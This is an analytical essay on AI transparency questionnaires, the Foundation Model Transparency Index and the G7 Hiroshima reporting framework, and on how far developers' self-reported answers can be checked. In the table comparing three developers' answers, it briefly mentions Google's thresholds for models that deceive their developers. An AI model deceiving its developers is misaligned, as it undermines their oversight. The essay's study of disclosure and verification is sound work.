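# Disclosure questionnaires for frontier AI developers: what the answers can and cannot show

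## How a disclosure questionnaire works

A disclosure questionnaire is a fixed set of questions that an outside body asks several AI developers so that readers can compare their answers. A developer here is a company that trains general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude. Frontier developers train the most capable models; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the state of the art. The questions cover privacy, training data, security, company governance and incidents. An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or in which someone misused or breached it.

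Most of the answers are self-reports that nobody outside the developer checks. A typical yes-or-no question is "Do you train on users' conversations?", which matters to anyone who has typed a medical worry into a chatbot. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tried to answer this and some related questions for six American developers. They read 28 documents that the companies had published, but still had to enter "Not Specified" in many cells of their tables.

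### From question to published score

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), an annual academic scoring of developers, divides the work into steps that most questionnaires share. The researchers design the questions, select companies, gather information, score it, go back to the companies to clarify their practices, and then publish.

The scored items are called indicators, and each comes with a written rule for what earns the point or grade. Scores depend heavily on that rule, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned eight loosely worded pledges into 30 yes/no indicators. One is whether the company takes steps to protect children, and almost any company can point to at least one such step. The choice of indicators also determines which readers the questionnaire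 serves. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026), in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, point out that investors, governments, civil society groups and AI researchers make different decisions and need different information for them.

The choice of companies can also distort a comparison. One of the White House pledges was to secure model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero on it. Some of those companies largely do not develop models, so the question was a poor fit for them.

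A project can collect answers by sending the questions to the developer or by searching what the developer has already published. Most do some of both, because developers may decline the whole questionnaire or leave a question blank, which is called non-response. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that five of nine companies completed the 2026 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. The reviewers graded all nine anyway, largely on public evidence.

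Scorers then need a rule for missing information. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever their search found no sufficient public documentation, so a company with a zero may do nothing, or may do the work without documenting it publicly. This rule suits a disclosure score, which measures how much a developer reveals, but it would be a poor way to measure how well a developer behaves. The team behind the Transparency Index openly accepted this consequence. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a company that admits it does not pay its workers a living wage still earns the point for admitting it. By the same logic, a developer that announces it trains on every chat scores higher than one that trains on none but never says so.

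Companies usually see their draft scores before publication. In 2023 the Stanford-led team reviewed the companies' rebuttals and changed scores where it thought the objections were justified. This step catches errors but favours developers that can spare staff to respond. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own transparency reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher.

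### Four ways to ask about conversations

Suppose a questionnaire asks whether a developer trains on users' conversations and allows only yes or no. The answers fit in a table, and a flat "no" has some value because later evidence can contradict it. But a "yes" can hide a change in policy. Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on a conversation only if the user had explicitly opted in; under the new policy, it trains unless the user opts out. An honest respondent would have ticked "yes" both before and after the change, although the default had reversed for most users. A single box also leaves no room for differences between products. OpenAI used consumer chats for training unless the user opted out, but used business customers' data only if the organisation opted in.

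An open question ("How do you use conversations in training?") lets the developer explain all this. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which runs a voluntary reporting scheme for AI developers, uses both forms. Its questionnaire has a yes/no item on whether the organisation runs an insider threat detection programme close to an open one on how it handles vulnerabilities and incidents. With open questions, the respondent decides what to leave out and how firmly to state the rest. Google and Meta wrote in their policies that they *could* use conversations for training, which would be true whether a company trained on all of them or none. King and colleagues read such wording as a yes unless the company explicitly ruled the practice out. This is a sensible way to read legal drafting, but it is still an inference. Free text is also hard to code consistently. King and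 colleagues write that Google offers no clear way to opt out, but they list an opt-out mechanism for Google in their table.

Asking for the governing document leaves a developer less room to improvise. The reader gets dated wording that they can compare with next year's version and quote back to the company. However, the reader cannot tell whether it is the right document, or the only one. King and colleagues needed at least six documents to piece together OpenAI's practices. Amazon's privacy policies did not mention AI training, and the researchers found the relevant notice only in the chatbot's interface. A developer could send its main privacy policy in good faith and still leave the question unanswered.

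The most demanding version of the question requires figures for each product, showing what share of last year's conversations went into training and how many users had opted out. Wan and colleagues ask for less, namely the five largest sources of usage data by volume and how users of those products learn that their data is used. Figures by product would show whether training on conversations is marginal or central and where the line between consumers and businesses falls. They would also give an auditor something to recompute. But they would still be self-reported, and a developer's definitions can shrink them, for example by excluding chats once the names have been stripped out, or a thumbs-down on a reply. A reader would need the counting rules along with the numbers, and would still not know whether personal details from the chats can resurface in the model's replies.

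### Policy, practice and effect

All four versions leave open what the developer's answer covers. The developer may mean that a policy exists, that its staff and systems follow the policy, or that following it achieves the policy's purpose. Below, "practice" means what the developer does, as distinct from what it says or has written down.

A developer's policy on chats, its practice and the effect on users can all differ. A developer may have a policy of keeping opted-out chats out of training, but its engineers may not filter out every such chat. Even if the filter works perfectly, users may remain exposed, for instance because the company trained an earlier model on their chats before they opted out. Microsoft, for example, states that it removes names, phone numbers and similar identifiers from chats before training. King and colleagues grant that this reduces some risks but doubt that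 it solves the problem, since people reveal themselves through context and language models are good at inferring personal facts from it.

Other fields make much the same division. Under the *Risk Management Framework (RMF)* from NIST, an American standards agency, assessors check whether security controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". In *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, the sociologists Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell call the gap between policy and practice one form of "decoupling". They argue that a second form, a gap between means and ends, has become more common and does more damage. An organisation can do everything it promised and monitor itself closely without getting nearer to its goal. If they are right, a questionnaire that confirms a developer follows its policies still misses a good part of the problem.

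Wan and colleagues use indicators that cover policy, practice and effect. They ask which uses a developer forbids, what its statistics show about how often it enforces those rules, and whether it has measured what its safety mitigations accomplish. The developer receives each point for disclosing the information, and the scorers do not test whether it is true.

### What stands behind an answer

How much to trust an answer depends on what the developer offers to support it. The table uses the claim "we do not train on the conversations of users who opt out" as an example.

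| Support | What it would look like | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | A sentence in the survey reply | Anything, including an honest mistake by whoever filled in the form |
| Published document | A dated privacy policy with the same promise | Engineers may not follow it; another document may contain exceptions |
| Testable artefact | An opt-out switch, or a model that outsiders can probe for phrases they planted in chats | The switch may not control every copy of the data; a probe that finds nothing does not rule out training |
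| Outside inspection | An auditor compares training data with opt-out records | The problem may lie in systems the auditor did not sample, or the company may have hidden it |

Verifying an answer means comparing it with evidence that the developer did not choose, so a demonstration the developer stages does not count. Only the last two rows offer a way to verify answers.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of audit. The lowest takes a few weeks to a few months and might cost $300,000 to $600,000. Auditors test the AI system directly but mostly accept the company's statements about itself. They can find dangerous capabilities and obvious gaps in the documentation, but they cannot detect whether the company's practices differ from what it has documented. A reader would therefore learn little more about the handling of opted-out conversations than from the privacy policy. The next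 level takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. Auditors see samples of training logs, parts of the training data and records of internal decisions. They can catch a company departing from its own policy in the areas they examine, provided it is not actively deceiving them. Audits designed to uncover deliberate deception were not yet feasible when the paper appeared in January 2026.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites the tobacco companies, whose own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for public statements stressing uncertainty. This doesn't show that AI developers lie, but it does show that a company's public answers can differ from its internal findings for decades before outsiders can prove it. For AI, the report recommends "trust but verify". Developers should disclose what they know, since they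 know their systems best, and someone independent should be able to check it.

### Who asks, and what they can do about a bad answer

Researchers who produce academic indexes have the least power. If an answer is missing, they can look for the information themselves, as Wan and colleagues did for six of the 13 companies they scored in 2025. If they can't find it, they can withhold the point. They often have no way of knowing that an answer is false, but if they find out, they can correct the score and publish the correction.

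A campaign group has the same tools and uses them more forcefully. The stated purpose of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is to make safety practices visible and comparable, and so create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Companies that ignore the survey still get a grade, and journalists name them, as they did Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral in 2026. How much this hurts a company depends on how much its customers, investors or staff care. Because the group wants a particular outcome, its choice of indicators deserves scrutiny, even though an outside panel assigns the grades.

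Voluntary intergovernmental schemes rely on respondents to vouch for their own answers, and developers can choose not to take part. In the OECD scheme, organisations attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge. They report every year and may be asked for additional submissions in between. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD lists participants but stresses that a listing is not an endorsement or certification. The first round produced 25 reports.

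A regulator, by contrast, may be able to compel an answer, demand the underlying records and penalise a falsehood, depending on the statute. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission can require businesses to tell consumers how they use personal data and then hold them to what they said. King and colleagues count three companies that the commission forced to delete both the personal data they had used to train AI systems and the resulting algorithms. They note that, as of 2025, it had taken no such action against a large developer of language models. California and the European Union have since added specific duties to disclose training data. A privacy policy is therefore worth more than the same words in a survey reply, at least where a regulator is willing to act on it.

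### Where the questionnaires came from

Researchers started the practice of documenting AI systems in a standard form. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet explaining why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected it and what it is suited for. A year later Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a short document giving a trained model's intended uses and test results. Wan and colleagues cite both in the literature behind their indicators. Makers fill in both forms about their own work, and no outsider asks their competitors the same questions. Model cards became common among developers, but King and colleagues describe them as optional and unstandardised, with no requirement to reveal where the training data came from.

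Governments began asking AI developers for safety commitments and disclosures in 2023. In July, the White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Eight more signed in September, and Apple followed in 2024. The commitments included testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights and reporting publicly on what the companies' systems could and could not do. In autumn 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its summit at Bletchley Park. The White House set no penalties and no means of monitoring its commitments, so outsiders had to check whether companies kept them. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index appeared in October 2023, and eight of the ten companies it covered had signed the commitments. Wang and colleagues later assessed the public record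 up to the end of 2024, and the average company scored 53% on their rubric.

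## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has scored AI developers on 100 yes/no questions since 2023. A foundation model is a large model that people adapt for many uses, so the term means much the same as "general-purpose AI model". Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) hosts the index, which has had three editions.

| Edition | Developers scored | Where the answers came from | Mean score | Top score |
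|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents that the researchers found | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports written by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven company reports, six written by the researchers | 40.69 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reused the 100 questions from the first edition. The 2025 edition replaced most of them, so differences between its mean and the earlier means in the table may partly reflect the new questions.

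### How the 2025 edition worked

The index has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 are "upstream" and concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and how the company released it. The other 36 are "downstream" and concern who uses the model and how the company handles misuse. Each indicator has a short definition, notes on what earns the point and a made-up example of a good answer.

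The team drafted the indicators between January and March 2025, sent them to outside reviewers, and wrote to 23 companies in late April. Seven agreed to submit reports: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. These companies had four weeks, or six if they asked, to answer all 100 questions about their flagship model. The researchers then chose six other companies they thought too important to leave out (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) and compiled reports for them from company websites, technical papers and regulatory filings.

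Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 answers. They agreed on 89.4% of them, compared with about 85% in both earlier editions, and settled the remaining 138 by discussion. This level of agreement is good evidence that the scoring rules are clear enough for two people to apply in the same way. It doesn't show whether the answers are true, because two scorers can give a false answer the same score.

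All 13 companies then received their draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. Many followed up with long email exchanges or video calls. Wan and colleagues report that, on average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on 18.9 indicators and their scores rose by 9.71 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. These gains are large for a ranking in which Google, Amazon and OpenAI finished within six points of one another. Of the six companies that had not written their own reports, only Anthropic and DeepSeek took part in this stage.

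### What earned a point

The first indicator covers how the developer acquired the data used to build its model. The notes list seven possible methods, including crawling the web, licensing data and using data from the company's own products. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* lists each of IBM's answers with the rule and the score. IBM named four methods (existing public datasets, crawling, licensing and synthetic data) and got the point. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, OpenAI's answer to the same question mentions publicly available information, information from partners, and "information that our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". The scorers gave it zero because "the exact data acquisition methods used are unclearly stated". That is strict, but I think most readers would agree with the scorers, because a person who wants to know whether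 their chats went into the model can't tell from a phrase that groups users with paid trainers.

Several scoring rules also give the point to a developer that says it does nothing. IBM earned points for stating that it has no mechanism for detecting text written by its models and that it does not work with any government body on evaluations after release. But the rules are inconsistent about such admissions. IBM also admitted that it had not measured train-test overlap, meaning how many of the test questions were already in the training data, and received no point. It received another zero because it published no statistics on how often it enforces its usage rules, although it would have earned the point by reporting that it never enforces them.

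The strangest case is a pair of neighbouring indicators on safety training. The first covers the results of risk tests before and after a company's mitigations, and the second covers the code and prompts needed to repeat those tests. For both, IBM answered that it does not measure risk before the mitigations, because the model at that stage is unsuitable for the usual tests. The answer scored one on the first indicator and zero on the second. The scorers explained that the first indicator has an exception for a developer that "does not mitigate risk in this way", while the second has one only for a developer that does not mitigate risk at all. Yet IBM had said two questions earlier that it does mitigate risk, through fine-tuning, so neither exception clearly fits. Wan and colleagues list IBM among just three companies that disclose evaluations of how well their mitigations work, but IBM's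 answer contains no such evaluation.

### Results and refusals

The final scores were as follows. Wan and colleagues also give 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in some places, but only the scores below average to the 40.69 they report.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 67 to 75 | 66 | Company |
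| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | Researchers |

(The range for AI21 Labs reflects a published statement that it fell by less than ten points.)

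Three high scorers pull the mean up, and the median score was 35. Companies were most secretive about training data. They averaged 15% on the five indicators for data properties, such as the size of the dataset and the languages in it, and eight of the 13 scored zero. They averaged 31% on the 12 indicators for data acquisition. Only IBM named the sources from which it licenses data, although the press has reported many such deals. No company disclosed train-test overlap for its published test results, so outsiders cannot tell how far a high score reflects memorised answers. All 13 did publish their terms of use and a log of changes to the model.

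Information about use was also scarce. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that in 2023 no developer disclosed much about its model's effects, such as the number of users or how people could seek redress for harm. Two years later, the average score for usage data was 25%, and even that overstates how much developers disclosed, because IBM scored 80% partly by stating, in identical words on three indicators, that it has no access to usage data.

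The three highest-scoring developers all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers, who take on some of a model's risks when they build on it, have more reason than consumers to ask what went into it. The five large American developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored between 31 and 46. The researchers guess that such companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but gain little from a very good one.

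According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before. Zhipu AI and Stability AI did not reply. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia, Adobe, Baidu, Cohere and 01.AI declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that focus on business customers, although the top-scoring company has that focus.

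Even companies that took part, or at least responded, refused to answer individual questions. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publish the information for 33 indicators. Anthropic answered 27 with a stock sentence about proprietary information and competitive advantage. Google declined 30 and gave more specific reasons for some. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers poison the data, and that figures for computing power could help rivals work out its methods. It also objected that the industry has no standard way to report environmental impact.

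These reasons are not equally good. The Index accepts estimates of energy use as long as the developer explains its method, and IBM produced one by multiplying three numbers. The concern about trade secrets is stronger. Google argued that specific figures for computing power reveal more when combined with a model's architecture and a summary of its data, and the Index covers all three. Developers need to give computing power to only one significant figure, which may reduce the risk. IBM did disclose its costs, but for a model with 8 billion parameters that cost about $10 million to build, and a company training one of the world's most capable models has more to lose from such a disclosure.

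### How much of the fall was real

The mean score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, and Wan and colleagues write in their abstract that earlier progress on transparency "has deteriorated". But the two means cover different groups of companies. Among the nine companies scored in both years, the mean fell from about 55 to 49, a drop of five or six points instead of 17. The four companies new to the Index in 2025 averaged 21.5, while the published figures imply that the five that dropped out after 2024 had averaged in the low to middle 60s.

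Even that smaller figure comes from comparing answers to different questions. In 2025, 55 of the 100 indicators were new, 36 were reworked versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same. The researchers deliberately made several indicators harder to satisfy, while other changes made points easier to earn, and nobody has worked out the net effect on scores. A company could once earn a point for any clear description of what its model can do, even one as empty as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained for in the final stages of training. A company that calls its test results reproducible must now release the code and prompts. Among the easier changes, the team now asks for the five largest data sources instead of all of them, and gives credit to a developer that says its cloud provider holds the missing information.

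Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but left them to the researchers in 2025. Reports written by the researchers averaged 25 points, compared with 54 for those written by companies. Part of the reason is that a company can reveal information in its report that nobody could have found by searching. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that wrote their own reports scored any points. But companies that decline to write reports may also be more secretive in general. To test this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as downloadable model weights. Companies that had written reports averaged 4.6 of the six points, and the others averaged 3.5. Both explanations therefore seem to hold, though six indicators and 13 companies are too few to show how much each contributes.

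Wan and colleagues name all of these possible causes but do not estimate how much each contributed to the fall. They do show that particular companies now disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Meta gave both the type and the number of chips used for Llama 2, but only the type and the total hours for Llama 4. It also published no technical report for Llama 4, and so no longer describes which behaviours it restricts. OpenAI's account of how it enforces its usage rules shrank from a paragraph to little more than a remark about refusing some image requests.

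One of the paper's examples reflects a change in how a company releases its models. Mistral lost a point because its 2024 flagship had open weights and its 2025 flagship did not. The Index counts this as a loss of transparency, even though Mistral said plainly in both years whether the weights were open.

Comparing the nine returning companies on the nine unchanged indicators would be the cleanest test of whether they have become less transparent. Wan and colleagues use these indicators to find examples but don't publish how many points were gained and lost. On the available evidence, Meta and OpenAI have clearly become less forthcoming on several matters, while IBM and Writer have become more forthcoming. The industry-wide drop of 17 points is mostly due to changes in which companies were scored and what they were asked.

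### What happened when the researchers asked

The 2024 edition provides stronger evidence that questionnaires are useful. In 2023 the researchers scored only what they could find in public. Six months later they asked the companies directly about the same 100 indicators and published the replies. Companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, and every company that appeared in both editions disclosed something new. For AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer, new disclosures accounted for roughly half of their points.

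Readers could see which answers were new. In Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), for example, the entry for data size gives 2.5 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and is marked as not new because IBM had already published the figure. The claim that the index prompted the new disclosures is fairly convincing, since they appeared in a document that existed only because the researchers had asked for it. Some companies might have published parts of the information later anyway.

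Much of the new information was easy to disclose. Several companies clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, or explained how their usage policies worked. Other details had been harder to obtain. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power and what hardware they used to build their flagship model.

Asking companies for information also had some effect in 2025. Most of the White House signatories had scored zero on protecting their model weights, but eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 Index disclosed their measures. Wan and colleagues credit this partly to new answers from the companies. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because the two groups of companies differ and a developer can earn the Index's point by saying it has no protections.

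Disclosures obtained this way do not necessarily last. AI21 Labs reported its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024. In 2025 it withheld all three and wrote instead about the sustainability programmes of its cloud providers.

### Whether anyone checked the answers

The researchers never compared a company's answers with independent evidence. The scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough to satisfy the rule. When the company reviews the draft, it can correct mistakes about itself, but it has little reason to point out those in its favor. For the six reports they wrote themselves, the researchers searched only official company sources. They excluded media and other third-party material because it could bias the results and the company might not have confirmed it. This restriction is reasonable for a measure of what companies disclose, but it also means that a news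 story contradicting a company's answer would not affect the company's score.

Some answers are easy to check. For example, anyone can confirm IBM's point for open weights by downloading them. Other answers can at least be checked against each other. IBM reported that it trained its Granite 3.0 8B model on 768 chips over 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours, but running that many chips continuously for 120 days would use about 2.2 million. Long pauses or periods with fewer chips in use may explain the difference. In their published comments, the scorers repeated the figures without asking for an explanation, and IBM received the points.

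IBM said that it acquired no new human-generated data, and this statement earned it three points, including the point for disclosing how data workers are paid and protected. But IBM also listed Scale among the companies it licenses data from, and the Index's notes give Scale AI as an example of a source of new human-generated data. Both of IBM's statements can be true if Scale sold it an existing dataset, but a reader would need to see the contract to know.

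At least 14 of IBM's 95 points came from answers in which IBM said that it did not engage in a practice, that a question did not apply, or that it lacked the information or could not share it. Several of these answers are useful. For example, "IBM does not use your work to improve IBM models" is a definite promise to customers, which IBM also makes in its product documentation. Others, such as the three answers about usage data, give the reader little information.

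IBM's 95 therefore shows that it answered nearly every question in the form the scorers wanted. Wan and colleagues note that almost all its answers follow the format of the examples they supplied. The score also shows that a company can publish its training costs, energy use and data sources and stay in business. It does not show that the figures are right, or that IBM's models are safer than those of Anthropic, which scored 46. Wan and colleagues disclose that CRFM and its parent institute at Stanford have partnerships with IBM and Google, and state that these did not affect the scores. Every answer and score is public, so sceptics can review each one.

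### An AI agent as a researcher

Compiling reports by hand took the team weeks, so Wan and colleagues tested whether an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 model could do the searching. For each indicator, the agent could run up to ten web searches within the company's own sites and read any PDFs it found there. It covered the same six companies as the human team, and team members then compared the two sets of findings.

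On average, the agent found relevant information that the humans had missed on 13 indicators per company, and the humans found information that the agent had missed on eight. The agent did better for five of the six companies and tied with the humans for Alibaba. Its advantage was greatest on downstream questions, where it added something on nearly nine indicators per company and missed something on fewer than three. The humans did better on upstream questions. The researchers think this is because facts about training tend to be deep inside a few technical documents, while facts about policies and products are scattered over many web pages.

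The agent also returned material that looked relevant but wasn't, and recognizing it often took an expert. Wan and colleagues do not report how often this happened, so the comparison shows what the agent and the human team each found, but not how much work it took to filter the agent's results. The judges were also members of that human team. People set every published score. Claude 4 dates from 2025, so a newer model would probably do better, but it still could not find information that a company has not made public.

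The human team had missed a good deal of information that the agent found, which is the more worrying result for anyone relying on the Index. The researchers added the agent's valid findings to the six reports in 2025. They had no such help in 2023, so some of the zeros in that edition may have reflected an incomplete search.

### Weights, conduct and the next edition

Critics can fairly object that the Index gives every indicator the same weight. Publishing a change log, which every company does, counts for as much as disclosing the size of the training data. The total also hides differences that some readers will care about more than the ranking. Anthropic finished 14 points above DeepSeek but earned at most three of the 34 upstream points, fewer than DeepSeek did. The researchers respond by publishing the component scores as well as the total. Stanford HAI makes the indicator scores available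 in a public repository, and Wan and colleagues break the 2025 results into 15 topics. A reader who cares mainly about training data can rank the companies on those indicators alone.

Since 2023, the researchers have accepted the criticism that the Index rewards disclosure and ignores conduct, as their example of the underpaid workers shows. They defend transparency as "an instrumental good" because policymakers, journalists, customers and investors can use what companies reveal to put pressure on them. This division of labour is sensible, but it depends on somebody else checking the disclosures.

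Wan and colleagues expect a 2026 edition to show more openness about training data, because EU law now requires developers to publish a summary of it. In July 2026 the project's website still listed the December 2025 edition as the latest. If the next edition keeps the 2025 indicators, its scores will be directly comparable with the previous edition's for the first time since 2024.

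## The G7 Hiroshima reporting framework

The Hiroshima reporting framework is a voluntary questionnaire about how organisations manage the risks of advanced AI. The OECD runs it on behalf of the G7 and publishes the answers in full. It does not score them, so readers have to make their own comparisons.

### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 launched its Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at a summit in Japan in May 2023 and adopted a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that December. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, two American research organisations, recounts the history. The code lists 11 actions, including identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly, authenticating AI-generated content and developing technical standards. It is voluntary, and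 in March 2024 the G7 promised to find a way to monitor whether companies follow it.

The OECD tested a draft questionnaire with 20 organisations from ten countries between July and September 2024, according to the Italian G7 presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The group included global technology companies, start-ups, universities and firms specialising in AI auditing. The final version came out on 7 February 2025, with a first deadline in mid-April. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* lists 13 companies that promised at the launch to take part. All 13 did, although Amazon was six months late.

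Sources put the number of reports in this first round at 19, 20 or 25, and the OECD's dated list shows that each figure was right at a different time. There were 19 reports by 23 April 2025, the number given in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. TELUS Digital submitted the 20th in May, in time for the OECD's September analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*. Four more organisations had reported by late November, so Bogen and colleagues had 24 to study, and Infosys submitted the 25th at the end of December. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* states that the September analysis covered all 25, but this must be a mistake, because five of them arrived after it was published.

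### What the questionnaire asks

The first version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, has 39 questions in seven sections. The sections cover:

1. identifying and evaluating risks
2. managing risks and securing information
3. publishing information about AI systems
4. company governance and incidents
5. labelling AI-generated content
6. safety research
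7. "advancing human and global interests", which includes work on the UN's development goals

Each section lists the actions in the code that it relates to, and these lists overlap a good deal. Action 4, on sharing information and reporting incidents, appears in four of the seven sections, so a reader who wants to know how a company carries it out has to combine answers from all four.

Nearly all the questions are open-ended. The first begins "How does your organization define and/or classify different types of risks", and a later one asks how the organisation protects privacy. Only one question is restricted to a yes or no answer. It asks whether the organisation uses incident reports, including other organisations' reports, to help identify risks. Many others begin with "Does your organization" but provide a text box, so a respondent can write just "yes" or several paragraphs.

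### Three developers' answers

The table compares three developers' answers to the opening question about types of risk, including "unreasonable risks". The answers come from Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) and the reports that Google and OpenAI filed under the same title.

| Developer | Answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One sentence referring readers to a section of its Transparency Hub, a part of its own website | Everything, unless the reader follows the reference |
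| Google | It has a taxonomy of risks, including safety, privacy and security. It also sets "Critical Capability Levels", thresholds for misuse and for models that deceive their developers | What the thresholds are, and which risks Google would call unreasonable |
| OpenAI | A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development. It also sorts risks into acceptable, needing mitigation and unacceptable | Where the line between acceptable and unacceptable lies |

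OpenAI comes closest to answering the question. Google and OpenAI can be compared on one point, since both describe thresholds that trigger extra precautions, and a reader can look up the policies they name. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets thresholds, but Anthropic refers to it elsewhere in its report. Of Anthropic's 39 answers, 32 only refer the reader to other documents, mostly the Transparency Hub. The company can edit those pages at any time, so a reader who checks them a year later may not find the answer Anthropic gave in April 2025.

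All three companies answered "yes" to the question about incident reports. Only Google used the comment box to explain, mentioning feedback from users and an agreement to share information with other members of the Frontier Model Forum. It gave no example of a risk it had identified from another company's report. Readers can easily compare the three answers but learn almost nothing from them about how the companies differ.

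The OECD asks organisations whether they provide information about the sources of their training data "as appropriate". Google answered yes and pointed to its model cards and technical reports. OpenAI said it gives general information "at a high level" because of trade secrets. Later that year, Google withheld details of its training data from the Transparency Index, citing security. Google's two answers are consistent, because "as appropriate" lets each company decide how much information to provide.

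Outsiders can check a few of the claims in these reports. Anthropic says it publishes a model card or an addendum with every model release, which anyone can check by looking through the releases. Google says that Google Cloud, the Gemini app and Google Workspace are certified under an international standard for managing AI, which the certifying body could confirm. OpenAI names two outside organisations, METR and Apollo Research, that tested its o1 model, and they could confirm this. But outsiders would need internal records to check Google's statement that it has "mature incident management", or OpenAI's that it reviews the root causes of significant incidents.

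### Whether anyone checks the reports

The OECD does not check whether the answers are true. According to the OECD's *Frequently Asked Questions*, its staff verify only that the organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. A company can pass the completeness check with very little information. In response to the question about projects and investments that advance AI safety, OpenAI wrote only "See response to question 5b", which is its answer about labelling and watermarking AI-generated content. That answer contains little about safety research, although OpenAI described such research at length two questions earlier.

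The OECD may ask for supporting information that it does not publish. It can also remove an organisation from its list of participants if it finds that the organisation knowingly gave false information or acted inconsistently with its report. However, the rules don't assign anyone to look for such cases. In practice, a journalist, a researcher or an employee would probably have to notice the discrepancy and report it to the OECD.

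### What two studies found

The OECD's own analysis, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, mostly describes what the 20 organisations said they do. Larger technology firms tended to focus on risks to society as a whole and had more advanced ways of evaluating them. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had adopted technical tools such as watermarks. Companies that sell to other businesses disclosed information mainly through contracts, which the public doesn't see. An earlier OECD review of the first 19 reports, *Shaping trustworthy AI*, called practices on training data "inconsistent".

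These findings are a useful guide to the reports, but they rest on unverified answers. The finding about larger firms is especially uncertain, because those firms may have better practices or just more people to write about them.

Bogen and colleagues read the 24 reports then available, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed practitioners, civil society groups and some of the framework's designers. The survey drew 110 responses, and researchers were the largest group among those who gave an affiliation. It deliberately included organisations that had not submitted a report, whereas the OECD and a team at the University of Tokyo had relied on those that had.

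The reports were hard to compare. They ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). About a third relied on references to their own earlier answers. Some organisations had little to say on whole sections because the questions did not fit their business. TELUS Digital, for instance, marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

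Bogen and colleagues see this flexibility as both a strength and a weakness. It let a consultancy with fewer than ten employees and a company the size of Microsoft answer the same questions, but it also left them to decide what the questions meant. Some companies told the OECD they were unsure whether to describe the whole organisation or a particular system.

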